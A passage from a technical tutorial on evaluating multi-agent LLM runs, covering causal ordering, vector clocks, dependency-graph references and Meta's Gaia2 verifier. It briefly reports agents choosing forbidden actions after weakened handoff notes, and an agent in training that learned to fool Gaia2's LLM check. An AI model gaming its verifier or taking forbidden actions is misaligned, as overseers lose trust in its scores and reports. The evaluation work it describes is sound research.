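Allowing several references creates a further risk, because the TES formula selects the best one separately for each agent. Suppose the customer could travel on Monday or Tuesday, and there is a set of references for each day. F books a flight for Monday and H books a room for Tuesday. Each agent matches one of its references perfectly, but the customer has no room for Monday night. The evaluator should choose a single set of references for the whole team and score every agent against it.

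### What the scores capture in a strict chain

These scores work much better when only one agent can act at a time. In the version of the trip where H has to wait for the flight's arrival time, run 1's low ASR would be justified. A missing transition would mean that an agent had skipped or misdirected a handoff, and a low TES would show which agent had departed from its procedure. If every agent has only one turn, the order of the agents and each agent's sequence together determine the whole run. Perfect transition and individual scores then mean an exact match, and an imperfect score helps locate the mismatch.

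But even in a strict chain, a transition score doesn't measure the content of a handoff. Suppose the customer must arrive before six, and O tells F that an early arrival would be nice. F books a flight that lands at eight. The handoff went to the right agent, and F searched and booked in the right order, so every score in this section would be perfect.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of loss. In its synthetic office tasks, a reviewer correctly noticed an obstacle, such as a missing approval, and a note about it went to an agent that had to act. When the note left the obstacle for someone else to deal with, it lost its force as a requirement in 76.7% of cases, and the receiving agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. The researchers deliberately created conditions that could weaken the notes, so these rates don't show how often this happens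 in ordinary use.

They also found that a good final action can hide a bad handoff. With one set of mostly damaged notes, the receiving agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Prompting the agent to check for authorization reduced this to 1.6% without changing the notes. Restoring the full requirement to the notes reduced it to zero. An evaluator who looked only at the final action would see little difference between the two remedies, but the first leaves the damaged notes in place for any later agent that relies on them.

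Testing a handoff properly therefore involves checking what the next agent can do with it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) recommends measuring progress on a graded scale and comparing the results with runs that had no handover. It found that most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, which dropped observations that no agent had yet been able to interpret. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six receiving models on 1,039 tasks. Structured notes helped all six recover relevant evidence from a code repository and helped most of them continue unfinished work. The models that were best at recovering evidence weren't the best at continuing the work, so a handoff test should include the kind of work the next agent will have to do.

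## Deciding which event came before which

In run 1, the log lists the hotel search just before the flight search, but neither search affected the other. The transition scores treated adjacent events like these as a handoff, and LCS treated their order as something to match. To avoid these mistakes, an evaluator has to separate ordering that reflects a connection between events from ordering that is accidental. Researchers on distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by exchanging messages, worked out how to do this long before LLM agents existed.

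### The happened-before relation

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks. His system consists of processes, each with its own sequence of events, and sending or receiving a message counts as an event. Here, the processes are agents. An event $a$ happened before an event $b$, written $a \to b$, in these cases and no others:

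1. $a$ and $b$ belong to the same agent, and $a$ comes first.
2. $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is the receipt of that message.
3. There is an event $c$ such that $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

In the trip, the first clause puts `f1` before `f2`. The second puts O's delegation before both searches. The third, transitivity, puts `d` before `f2` because `d` comes before `f1` and `f1` comes before `f2`. Two different events $a$ and $b$ are concurrent if neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$ holds. Lamport interprets $a \to b$ to mean that $a$ could have affected $b$.

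The first clause needs care with LLM agents because a model can issue several tool calls in one message. Those calls run at the same time and can't use each other's results, so ordering them as logged would add a false constraint. Lamport considered it trivial to extend the definition to a process that splits into subprocesses, and an evaluator can do so by treating each simultaneous call as its own short-lived process.

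Happened-before is a strict partial order: no event happened before itself, and $a \to b$ and $b \to c$ imply $a \to c$. A total order also ranks every pair of different events. A linear extension of $\to$ is a total order $\prec$ of the same events in which $a \prec b$ whenever $a \to b$. The partial order of run 1 has six linear extensions, which are the six valid orders of the trip. Lamport points out that a run uniquely determines only the partial order, so turning it into a single sequence requires arbitrary choices.

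Schwarz and Mattern (1992) observe in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations* that concurrency isn't transitive. The hotel search `h1` is concurrent with both `f1` and `f2`, but `f1` happened before `f2`. An evaluator therefore can't simply sort a run into batches of parallel steps and ignore the order within each batch.

### Mazurkiewicz traces

In *Introduction to Trace Theory*, Mazurkiewicz starts from actions instead of messages. He declares which pairs of actions are independent, and all other pairs are dependent. Two sequences are equivalent if repeatedly swapping neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. A Mazurkiewicz trace is a complete set of equivalent sequences, treated as one behaviour. In monitoring software, "trace" instead means the record of a single run. In his example, $b$ and $c$ are independent and $a$ depends on both, so $abbca$,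 $abcba$ and $acbba$ form one Mazurkiewicz trace.

For run 1, F's actions are independent of H's, and all other pairs are dependent. Three swaps then turn the naive reference into run 1:

`d f1 f2 h1 h2 s` → `d f1 h1 f2 h2 s` → `d h1 f1 f2 h2 s` → `d h1 f1 h2 f2 s`

Similar swaps reach the other valid orders. They can't reach run 2, because `f2` would have to move past `s`, which depends on it.

The result depends on declaring independence correctly. Run 3 has the same log as run 1, but its agents share a budget. Both searches read the balance and both bookings change it. If two actions also count as dependent when they use the same data and at least one of them changes it, then only the two searches can swap. Run 3 is then equivalent to only one other sequence, `d f1 h1 h2 f2 s`, and not to the naive reference, where H searches after F has paid.

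Mazurkiewicz developed the theory partly because describing concurrency as a choice among interleavings confuses actual choices by the system with missing information about the order of independent actions. For example, if a log shows the hotel search first, the orchestrator may have started with the hotel because rooms were scarce, or the hotel website may just have been faster.

### Vector clocks for run 1

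Following chains of messages by hand is impractical when there are thousands of events. A vector clock automates it by giving each event a list of counts, one for each agent. An agent's count is the number of its events that happened before this one, plus one if this event is its own.

Each agent starts with a vector of zeros and attaches its current vector to every message it sends. At each event, it takes the largest value in each position from its own vector and any vectors it has received, then adds 1 to its own count. Schwarz and Mattern count sending and receiving as separate events. The vectors below instead include each send in the event before it and each receipt in the event after it, to keep the trip at six events.

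| Event in run 1 | How the agent gets the vector | Vector (O, F, H) |
|---|---|---|
| d | O adds 1 to its own count | (1, 0, 0) |
| h1 | H takes (1, 0, 0) from O and adds 1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| f1 | F takes (1, 0, 0) from O and adds 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| h2 | H adds 1 | (1, 0, 2) |
| f2 | F adds 1 | (1, 2, 0) |
| s | O combines (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) into (1, 2, 2) and adds 1 | (2, 2, 2) |

One vector is smaller than another if none of its counts is larger than the corresponding count in the other and the two vectors differ. Schwarz and Mattern prove that $a \to b$ exactly when the vector of $a$ is smaller than the vector of $b$. For example, (1, 0, 0) is smaller than (1, 2, 0), so `d` happened before `f2`. The vectors of `f2` and `h2` are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). The first has the larger count for F and the second has the larger count for H, so neither is smaller and the two bookings are concurrent,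 even though the log lists `h2` first. Of the 15 pairs of events in run 1, the four that combine an event of F with an event of H are concurrent, and the other 11 are ordered.

A single number per event can't always show whether one event happened before another or the two were concurrent. Lamport's logical clocks give each event a higher number than every event that happened before it. In run 1, `d` could get 1, the searches 2, the bookings 3 and the itinerary 4. The flight search then has a lower number than the hotel booking, although they are concurrent. In general, a vector needs one count per agent. Schwarz and Mattern cite a proof that no shorter vector can represent every possible run when vectors are compared this way.

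Sending vector clocks with messages adds modest overhead for LLM agents. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) measured a monitor that sends vector clocks and some other data with every message. For a code-review workflow with four agents, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB per message. In a synthetic test with 32 agents, the extra data grew to 17 KB per message, which could add up in a large swarm. If an orchestrator creates subagents during the run, the clocks can leave out agents whose count is still zero.

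If the log records which message each agent received and when, an evaluator can compute the vectors after the run, even if the agents didn't carry them during it.

### Four meanings of "before"

The statement that the flight booking came before the itinerary can mean four different things:

- Timestamp order: `f2` has an earlier recorded time than `s`.
- Possible influence: a chain of events and messages leads from `f2` to `s`.
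- Data dependence: O used something from `f2` when it produced `s`.
- Required order: the task demands that `f2` come before `s`.

In a well-behaved run, all four are often true together, so it is easy to check one and believe that one has checked another.

Timestamps can match the required order by luck. Suppose O sends the itinerary as soon as H reports, without waiting for F, but F happens to have booked a moment earlier. The log is `d f1 h1 h2 f2 s`, which is one of the six valid orders. But F's report hasn't reached O, so the vector of `s` is (2, 0, 2), which is incomparable with the (1, 2, 0) of `f2`. Run 2 has the same vectors. O made the same mistake in both runs, but an evaluator who looks only at the log's order will catch it only when F is slow. The reference for the trip should therefore require that O has received confirmation of both bookings before sending the itinerary, because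 the bookings may precede `s` by coincidence.

In an example from Bollig, an agent merges a software change after receiving a message that it passed its tests. A later test has already failed, but the agent hasn't yet received the message reporting this. A log sorted by sending time puts the failure before the merge, which makes the agent look careless even though it couldn't have known about the failure. Timestamps from different machines are even less reliable. If the clock on a subagent's machine is slightly slow, the subagent's search can appear to precede the delegation that caused it.

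An agent may receive a message and never use it, so possible influence doesn't imply data dependence. Suppose F tells H when the flight lands, and H then runs the same hotel search it would have run without the message. The flight booking happened before the hotel search, but the search didn't depend on it. Likewise, happened-before orders every pair of events within one agent, even when the later event doesn't depend on the earlier one.

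It is hard to establish whether an LLM agent actually used a message it received. If a booking call contains an identifier that only an earlier search returned, the call clearly depended on that search. But an agent may also use a message without copying any text from it, because anything in the model's context may shape its decision. An evaluator could delete the message and run the agent again, but a different result might be due to chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful multi-agent runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Testing whether an agent depended on a message would therefore probably take many reruns with and without it.

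One agent can also influence another without sending it a message. Suppose F writes the arrival time in a shared notes file, and H reads the file and picks a hotel with a night desk. Vectors computed from messages alone would make the two events look concurrent, even though H used F's data. Lamport described the same problem with an example in which someone makes a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on another computer. The system may place the second request first because it has no record of the call. The fix for a shared file is to log reads and writes and treat each write as a message to every agent that later reads it. This is worth doing wherever subagents share a file system, as they do in OpenAI's Agents API.

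The data dependencies in a run don't always match the order the task requires. The refund agent from Google's tutorial must check a customer's eligibility before paying, even though the payment call may need only an order number and an amount, neither of which comes from the check. H may have used the flight's arrival time to choose a hotel, but another good run could book a hotel with a 24-hour desk without knowing the time. A recording of one successful run can therefore include dependencies that the task doesn't require and omit ordering that it does. Someone has to supply the ordering requirements separately before a dependency graph can serve as a reference.

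### What a log has to contain

To recover which events could have influenced which, an evaluator needs at least the following:

- The agent behind each event, and the event's position among that agent's own events.
- An identifier for each message, recorded by both the sender and the receiver.
- A link from each subagent's work to the delegation that started it.
- Every read and write of shared state, with the version that each read returned.

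Receipt of a background subagent's report is best dated to the start of O's first model call whose input includes the report. The report may arrive earlier, while O's model is in the middle of a response, but it can't affect that response. Evaluators can identify the right call directly from a log that stores the full input of every model call.

In run 3, the version numbers would show that F and H both saw the balance before either had spent anything. A log of the two bookings alone would show that they add up to more than the budget, but not when each agent saw the balance.

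Common tracing tools record only part of this. OpenTelemetry, the industry standard for recording what distributed software does, stores each operation as a "span". A span has at most one parent, which is the larger operation it belongs to, and any number of links to causally related spans (Anderson and Reza, 2026, *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*). The itinerary depends on two bookings, so a single parent can't represent its dependencies, and the application has to add links. If it records only parents, O's delegation and itinerary and the subagents' work all fall under the same request in runs 1 and 2, and only the timestamps differ.

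Spans also don't record reads and writes by default. They can hold arbitrary extra attributes, including file versions, but someone has to write the code that records them. This is straightforward for a booking tool but much harder for an agent with a command line, where one short command can change hundreds of files.

A trace may also fail to link actions to delegations. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) cite earlier work showing that a conventional trace may contain every call and still not show which actions an agent took under which delegation. If O asks F for two different flights, for example, the log may not show which search belongs to which request. Sharma and Shah propose sending the work with identifiers for the delegation, its parent and the original intent. Their paper proposes an architecture and reports no experiments, but the identifiers are simple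 to add.

### Recording and replaying a run

Luan and colleagues built a system called SymTrace that records much of this information. It intercepts an agent system's calls to models and tools and stores each run as

$$S = \langle T, s_0, c, G, O, R \rangle.$$

Here $T$ is the task, $s_0$ the initial state, $c$ the configuration and $R$ the full requests and results. $G$ is an event-dependency graph. Each arrow in it stands for a data dependency, where one event uses another's output, or a control dependency, where one event determines whether another happens. $O$ is the order in which the events occurred. For run 1, the graph would have the arrows `d`→`f1`, `d`→`h1`, `f1`→`f2`, `h1`→`h2`, `f2`→`s` and `h2`→`s`, and the recorded order would be `d h1 f1 h2 f2 s`.

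SymTrace stores the order in which a run's events occurred separately from the graph, because one graph can allow several orders (its linear extensions). An evaluator needs the graph to judge which other orders would have been equivalent, and a developer needs the recorded order to reproduce the run.

To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents. Whenever an agent makes a request, SymTrace compares it with the next record and returns the stored result if the two match. If they don't, the replay stops. SymTrace switches back to live models and tools at a point the developer chooses, so the developer can change one step while keeping everything before it the same.

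Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure in 68.0% of attempts, compared with 80.8% for replays up to the point of failure. The improvement grew with the number of events SymTrace reused, from 9.8 percentage points for two or three events to 25.7 points for nine or more. An LLM judge decided whether two failures were the same, but in a manual audit of 72 judgments, the five confirmed errors were all reproductions that the judge had missed. The result is good evidence for storing complete results in order, but weaker evidence about whether the arrows in the graph are correct, because the experiment didn't test them separately.

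SymTrace's strict matching may reject valid replays when agents act concurrently, because it checks each request against its position in the recorded order but doesn't control which agent acts next. In run 1, H searched first. If F searched first during a replay, the request wouldn't match the next record and the replay would stop, although the new order is just as valid. Matching each agent's requests against that agent's own records would avoid this problem.

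Replaying an action's stored result also doesn't recreate the action's effects. If SymTrace returns the stored message that F booked a flight, the airline has no new reservation, and a live agent that later looks for one will find nothing. Luan and colleagues therefore require either that the developer restore the outside world to the right state or that the live part of the run not depend on it.

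### Checking an order and counting orders

Once an evaluator knows the required order, checking a run is fast. A program notes the position of each event in the log, then checks that every arrow in the required order points from an earlier event to a later one. The time this takes is proportional to the number of events and arrows, so even a run with thousands of events takes a fraction of a second. Computing vector clocks from a complete log is also fast, taking at most one update per agent for each event and message.

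Counting the valid orders is hard in general, and no fast method is known. The formula for independent agents in the section on fixed sequences works because each agent's steps form a separate chain. For partial orders in general, the problem is #P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Dittmer and Pak (2018), in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*, attribute this result to Brightwell and Winkler, who proved it in 1991, and show that it still holds for some very simple kinds of order.

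One of these is an order of height two, in which no chain has more than two events. An example is a set of searches followed by a set of bookings, where each booking needs the results of some of the searches. Another is an order of dimension two, which two sequences can determine completely. The trip has dimension two because the sequences `d f1 f2 h1 h2 s` and `d h1 h2 f1 f2 s` agree on exactly the pairs whose order matters. Counting the valid orders is easy with six events but can become impractical for larger orders of the same kind. A metric that based a run's credit on how many valid orders the task allows would need this count, but a pass-or-fail check does not.

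## Dependency graphs as reference trajectories

A dependency graph can replace the fixed sequence as the reference. It contains the actions that a good run needs, with an arrow from one action to another wherever the task requires that order. If no path of arrows connects two actions, they can come in either order.

More precisely, let $V$ be the set of expected actions, $E$ the set of arrows, and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the actions of the run. The run passes if each expected action $v$ can have its own position $p(v)$ in the run, such that

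- $a_{p(v)}$ is equivalent to $v$ for every $v$ in $V$,
- $p(u) < p(v)$ for every arrow $u \to v$ in $E$, and
- the run has no actions left over.

With all three conditions, the test accepts only the graph's linear extensions. Dropping the last condition permits extra actions. If the arrows form a single chain, the graph has one linear extension and the test is the same as exact match. If there are no arrows, the test is the same as the unordered mode in LangChain's agentevals. Most multi-agent tasks fall between these extremes, and a developer can add arrows only where the order matters.

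### The trip as a graph

The table of conditions for the trip translates into six arrows. Checking a run means comparing two positions for each arrow.

| Arrow | Positions in run 1 | Positions in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| d → f1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |
| d → h1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| f1 → f2 | 3, 5 | 2, 6 |
| h1 → h2 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
| f2 → s | 5, 6 | 6, 5 |
| h2 → s | 4, 6 | 4, 5 |

Run 1 passes because the first number is smaller in every row. Run 2 fails on `f2` → `s`, the dependency it violated. Of the 30 orders the environment permits, the graph accepts only the six valid ones. The graph also stays small as the task grows. For five subagents with four actions each, plus a shared start and end, 25 arrows describe all 305 billion valid orders.

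A run still passes the graph as drawn if O doesn't wait for F but F happens to have booked in time. To catch this, the developer can add an event for O's receipt of each subagent's report, with arrows from the booking to the receipt and from the receipt to the itinerary.

Run 3, in which F and H together overspend the budget, has the same log as run 1 and wrongly passes. Adding arrows to the graph can't fix this. The trip would be safe if either F or H finished before the other started, but a graph can't express "or" because all its arrows must hold at once. The runs `d f1 f2 h1 h2 s` and `d h1 h2 f1 f2 s` are both safe, and the only orderings they share are already in the graph, so any graph that accepts both also accepts run 3. Catching the overspending requires a test for conflicts over shared state.

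In run 4, the hotel cancels the room and H has to book another, so the run contains a booking that isn't in the graph. An evaluator who controls the environment can plan for this by adding the cancellation to the graph as an event, followed by the new booking. Otherwise, the run fails the comparison with the graph even though H made the correct repair.

### How the Gaia2 verifier works

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thoroughly documented verifier of this kind. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta with 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps and 101 tools. The simulation's clock keeps running while the agent thinks, and events such as incoming emails occur on their own schedule. For each scenario, human annotators drew a graph of the expected write actions (called oracle actions), the user's messages and the environment's events. *Proactive Agentic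 Orchestration* (2026) has since used the verifier to evaluate agents on 128 of the scenarios.

The verifier takes the agent's write actions in the order they happened and compares them with the graph as follows.

1. It counts the calls to each write tool. If the agent and the reference don't have the same count for every tool, the run fails immediately.
2. It sorts the oracle actions topologically, meaning that every action comes after all its parents (the actions with arrows leading to it).
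3. It takes the oracle actions one at a time and looks for an agent action that uses the same tool and isn't already part of another pair.
4. It compares the arguments of the two actions. Ordinary code checks those that must be exact, such as the identifier of the email that the agent is answering. An LLM judge checks flexible ones, such as the text of the reply, with the user's task as context.
5. It checks that the oracle action's parents have already been paired with earlier actions of the agent.
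6. If the oracle action has a required delay, it checks that the agent acted within a time window.
7. The run succeeds only if every oracle action has a partner.

Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, the documentation for the released software, describes the LLM judge as a set of specialized checks, including checks of a message's meaning, its signature, and leftover placeholders like "[Your Name]". The verifier skips the LLM if the two sets of arguments are identical. A developer can turn the LLM off and write a fixed rule for each expected action, which makes the verdicts fully reproducible.

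To apply these steps to the trip, suppose that O sends the itinerary by email. (A direct message to the user would end the turn in Gaia2 and start the verification.) The searches drop out because they are read actions, and the delegation because it changes nothing in the apps. This leaves three oracle actions, `f2`, `h2` and `s`, with arrows from both bookings to the itinerary. Run 1 becomes `h2 f2 s` and run 2 becomes `h2 s f2`.

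Both runs call each of the three tools once, so both pass the count. If the topological order is `f2`, `h2`, `s`, the verifier pairs the flight booking with the third write of run 2, then the room booking with the first, and then the itinerary with the second. Run 2 fails at this last step because the flight booking, a parent of the itinerary, happened after it. Run 1 passes because both bookings precede the itinerary.

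The released software's failure report shows the unmatched oracle action and the reason each attempted pair was rejected. For run 2, it would show the itinerary with causality as the reason, which points the developer directly to the mistake. The report is much less useful when a run fails the count check. It lists only the tools and their counts, because the verifier stops before pairing any actions.

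#### The time window

Some Gaia2 scenarios ask the agent to act at a particular time. In one of them, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and has to order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The annotator records the delay $\Delta t$ between the oracle action and its parent. According to the appendix of the Gaia2 paper, the delay in the agent's run must lie in the window

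$$[\Delta t - 5 \text{ s},\; \Delta t + 25 \text{ s}].$$

The agent can therefore order the cab between 175 and 205 seconds after sending the messages. This window leaves five times as much room for lateness as for earliness, although the paper elsewhere describes it as centred on the expected time. The released software defaults to 10 seconds before and 25 seconds after, so a cab order seven seconds early fails under the published rule but passes under the default. Anyone comparing timing scores should check which settings produced them.

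The verifier measures the delay from the agent's own earlier action, so one late step doesn't make all the following steps late. It skips the timing check for delays of a second or less, so annotators enter a delay of two seconds when a scenario calls for an immediate reaction. This gives the agent up to 27 seconds to react.

The clock runs while a model generates its output, so a timing failure may reflect a slow model or server instead of a bad decision. Froger and colleagues tested this in 2025 by stopping the clock during generation. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, which had failed every timed scenario, then solved 34.4% of them. GPT-5 is an old model, but any test that uses a real clock can confuse a slow model or server with a bad decision.

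#### Scenarios with several turns

In many scenarios, the environment reacts to what the agent did. For example, the agent schedules a property viewing with a friend and reports to the user, and then the friend replies with a different time. The annotators planned this reply assuming the agent had made the right appointment, so it may not make sense if the agent made a different one.

Gaia2 handles this by splitting the graph into turns, each of which ends when the agent sends the user a message. The verifier checks each turn, and the next one starts only if the agent passed, which avoids continuing a run that has already failed. On the test set, whose graphs are not public, the next turn starts regardless and verification has to come later. Either way, a run must pass every turn to succeed.

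### Why read actions are free

Gaia2 ignores read actions because there are usually many good ways to find the same information. In one scenario, the user asks which city most of their friends live in. The agent could start with the contacts and look up each conversation, or start with the conversations and look up each contact. The graph for a search scenario contains only one write action, the message with the answer, so any series of reads that leads to the right answer is acceptable.

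Leaving out the searches also makes the graph shorter and reduces the trip's valid orders from six to two. The agent still can't read without limit, because every call uses simulated time and a run ends after 200 steps.

A verifier can safely ignore reads if a correct write proves that the agent read what it needed, as a booking with a valid room identifier does. But a refund doesn't prove that the agent in Google's tutorial checked the customer's eligibility. Because the check is a read, a verifier that follows Gaia2's rule would pass a run that skipped it if the customer happened to be eligible. For tasks like this, the graph should include the required reads and leave the others unconstrained. Where any of several reads would do, a rule about what the agent must know before it pays the refund may be easier to write than a graph.

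Gaia2 is strict about writes because they can have effects that a check of the final state would miss. For example, an agent may enter an appointment in the wrong place and then correct it. The calendar ends up correct, but the other participants may already have received the wrong invitation. Froger and colleagues call this "destroy and repair" behaviour in their conference slides. Run 2 is similar, because its final state is normally the same as run 1's.

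### Validation on 450 labelled runs

To test the verifier, Froger and colleagues collected 450 runs by agents with various models and labelled each by hand as a success or a failure. They compared the verifier with an LLM judge that received all the agent's actions, all the oracle actions and the rules in a single prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Precision is the share of accepted runs that were labelled successes, and recall is the share of runs labelled successes that the verifier accepted.

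| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| LLM judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The LLM judge's figures imply that around 140 of the 450 runs were genuine successes. If so, the judge wrongly accepted about 100 failed runs, while the graph-based verifier wrongly accepted one or two and wrongly rejected about seven successful ones. A judge that accepts nearly as many bad runs as good ones would be close to useless as a reward signal in reinforcement learning.

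The graph-based verifier evidently doesn't depend much on a particular model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the model for flexible arguments, it still reached 0.96 agreement, 0.98 precision and 0.89 recall. The developers had written the prompts for Llama, which may explain the lower recall.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the graph itself, because the LLM judge had to count calls, compare times, follow the arrows and assess the texts all at once, while the graph-based verifier uses ordinary code for everything except the texts. A useful further test would have code handle the counting and timing and ask an LLM judge to check only the order. A current model would probably also do better on its own than Llama 3.3.

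The labels record the verdict that the verifier should have given, so the test mainly shows that the verifier applies its rules correctly. If an agent found a good solution that the rules forbid, the label was presumably "failure", and the verifier was counted as correct to reject it. The 0.95 recall may therefore overstate how often the verifier accepts a run that would have satisfied the user.

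The developers also ran simpler tests, in which they changed the oracle actions in ways that should or shouldn't matter and checked the verdict. Such tests take little effort and are worth copying. For the trip, a developer could generate all 30 possible orders and confirm that the verifier accepts the right six. But as Froger and colleagues point out, they only catch behaviour that someone anticipated. An agent trained against an early version of the verifier learned to fool its LLM check, and the developers added another check to fix this.

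### When agents replace the apps

One part of Gaia2 replaces the apps with agents. The main agent can no longer create a calendar entry itself, for example, and has to ask the calendar agent to do it. Froger and colleagues reused 160 existing scenarios and their graphs for this part. They needed no new annotation because the graphs describe changes to the apps, and a calendar entry is the same change whichever agent makes it.

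This helps considerably when the orchestrator decides during the run how many subagents to create. The graph of `f2`, `h2` and `s` works equally well whether O books everything itself, delegates to F and H, or brings in a third agent to compare prices. A reference that lists handoffs or gives each agent a separate sequence would need a new version for every division of labour.

In exchange, the verifier doesn't check which agent took each action. If only a payment agent may spend money, the developer has to require the agent's identity to match as well. The verifier also ignores messages between agents, so it can't distinguish a run in which O waited for F's report from one in which O didn't wait but happened to act at the right time.

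The test provides little evidence about agents that work at the same time. The agents in charge of the apps aren't fully autonomous. The main agent calls them to do a particular subtask, and they return a report. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced the underlying platform, describes them as part of the environment rather than as equal partners. The main agent also makes only one tool call per step in the standard setup, so these runs probably contained little concurrency.

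Froger and colleagues also let the agent make several calls at once on two other groups of scenarios. This usually saved time but had little effect on success rates, which changed by between −6.3 and +3.0 percentage points. They also note that some timed scenarios require simultaneous actions that the standard setup can't fully express.

The verifier should handle additional interleavings, because the graph accepts every order that respects its dependencies. It has not been tested on other effects of concurrent writes, such as two agents sending the same notification or one agent repeating a call that another had already completed. In those cases, the verdict depends on how the verifier treats equivalent and extra writes.

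### Equivalent, extra and near-identical writes

The verifier assumes that only one set of write actions solves the task. If the graph contains a message in the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app instead, the run fails, even if the recipient gets the same text. This assumption mostly holds in Gaia2 because its scenarios were written for the benchmark and specify the user's preferences precisely. Independent annotators then checked each scenario.

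Ordinary requests are less precise. A customer who asks for a hotel room near the station may be equally happy with any of twenty rooms. The developer can narrow the request ("the cheapest room within 500 metres of the station") or relax the comparison. The released software has a check that accepts an argument if it contains any of several strings, so the developer could list the suitable hotels. This check only helps if the actions stay the same. Taking a train instead of a flight requires a different tool, and therefore a second graph.

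Extra writes are harder to judge. Because of the count in the first step, a run fails if the agent splits one email into two or saves a harmless note. By default, Meta's only exception is one extra message to the user. The rule would work badly for coding agents, since one good run may edit a file three times and another thirty times. For coding agents, it makes more sense to test the finished code and count only actions with lasting consequences, such as a deployment.

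For bookings, payments and messages, though, counting is worth the occasional false alarm. AppWorld, another benchmark with simulated apps, has tests that check the resulting changes to the apps' databases. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found that, without a count, these tests accepted runs that had repeated a write, such as a second request for the same payment, on six tasks from two templates. After Abrich added a count, the tests rejected all six runs and still passed the correct ones. Concurrent agents have more opportunities for such duplicates, for instance if F and H each believe that the other has not yet told the customer about a delay.

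A compromise would be to count only the write tools where a repeated call does damage. Gaia2's exception for messages to the user is a small step in this direction.

The last weakness comes from pairing actions one at a time. Suppose two colleagues are travelling and one uses a wheelchair. The graph has two unordered actions, "book any double room" and "book an accessible double room". H correctly books the accessible room first and an ordinary one second. But if the verifier starts with "any double room", it can pair this with the accessible room, which is also a double room. Only the ordinary room is then left to match the accessible booking, so the run fails even though the opposite pairing would satisfy both requirements.

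Meta's documentation doesn't describe the verifier going back to try different pairs. Such mistakes can only cause false rejections, because every accepted run has a complete set of valid pairs. They can also make the failure report misleading. In the example, the report would include the claim that H never booked an accessible room.

Backtracking would solve the problem. When an oracle action has no partner left, the verifier would undo an earlier pair and try the next candidate. This could be slow if a run contains dozens of interchangeable actions, but most tasks have only a few. A simpler precaution is to make the conditions mutually exclusive, for example by including the traveller's name in each booking.

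## Partial credit for order and parallel work

Gaia2's verifier passes or fails a run as a whole, so a run with one misplaced step gets the same result as a run in complete disorder. Development and training can require a score that gives partial credit. With only pass or fail, a developer may fix three of an agent's four ordering mistakes and see no change in the pass rate, and a model in training learns nothing from a reward that is always zero.

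### The share of dependencies respected

The simplest such score is the share of the dependency graph's arrows that a run respects. If $E$ is the set of arrows and $p(v)$ is the position of action $v$ in the run, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{|\{(u,v) \in E : p(u) < p(v)\}|}{|E|}.$$

An arrow should count as broken if either of its actions is missing. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by doing less.

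Run 1 and the trip's other valid orders all score 1. Run 2 scores 5/6 because O sends the itinerary before F has booked the flight, which breaks one of the six arrows. Run 2 also scored 5/6 under LCS, but run 1 scored lower than that even though it is valid.

However, the score depends on how the developer draws the graph. The six arrows imply five more orderings, such as `d` before `s`. If those count too, run 2 breaks one of 11 constraints and scores 10/11. Scores are comparable only if every graph follows the same convention, such as counting the fewest arrows that produce the order or counting every ordering they imply.

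Including implied orderings makes the score more sensitive to how far an action is out of place. Suppose O sends the itinerary right after delegating, before anyone has searched, in one run, and between the searches and the bookings in another. Both runs break the same two arrows, `f2` → `s` and `h2` → `s`, so both score 4/6. With implied orderings, the first scores 7/11 and the second 9/11. But the number of implied orderings grows quickly in long chains. Ten steps in a row have nine arrows but 45 orderings, so one agent with a long routine job could dominate the score.

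Both conventions count every constraint equally. The graph for five subagents with four actions each has 25 arrows, so a run that breaks one of them scores 0.96, even if that arrow stops O from sending the itinerary early. The Agentic Success Rate similarly hid unconfirmed payments. A developer can avoid this by making the important arrows required and giving partial credit only for the rest.

*ParaAgent* (2026), a paper on training models to act in parallel, distinguishes two kinds of order between tools, which could help with scoring. In its graph of about 50,000 tools, an arrow is "hard" if one tool needs a value or state that another produces, and "soft" if the order is optional and may vary with the task. A panel of language models judged the pairs of tools, and about 71% of the resulting 147,503 arrows were soft. A score that counted soft arrows would mark down many valid runs. For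 5,258 pairs of tools, the arrows point both ways, so a run that calls each tool once has to violate one of them. But a score that counted only hard arrows could miss an order that only company policy requires, like the eligibility check before a refund, because the panel could easily label it soft.

### Scores for parallel calls

A model can issue several tool calls in one message, and some evaluators score how well it groups them. Their references are sequences of steps, each of which is a set of calls that can run together. To compare the scores, suppose that a single agent plans the trip without subagents. The reference is `{f1 h1} {f2 h2} {s}`, where braces enclose the calls in one message. Here are four possible runs:

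- Serial: `{f1} {h1} {f2} {h2} {s}`. This is valid but slow.
- Hotel first: `{h1} {h2} {f1} {f2} {s}`. This is also valid but slow.
- Early: `{f1 h1} {h2} {s} {f2}`. The agent sends the itinerary before booking the flight, as in run 2.
- Batched: `{f1 h1} {f2 h2 s}`. The agent writes the itinerary in the same message as the bookings, before it has seen their results.

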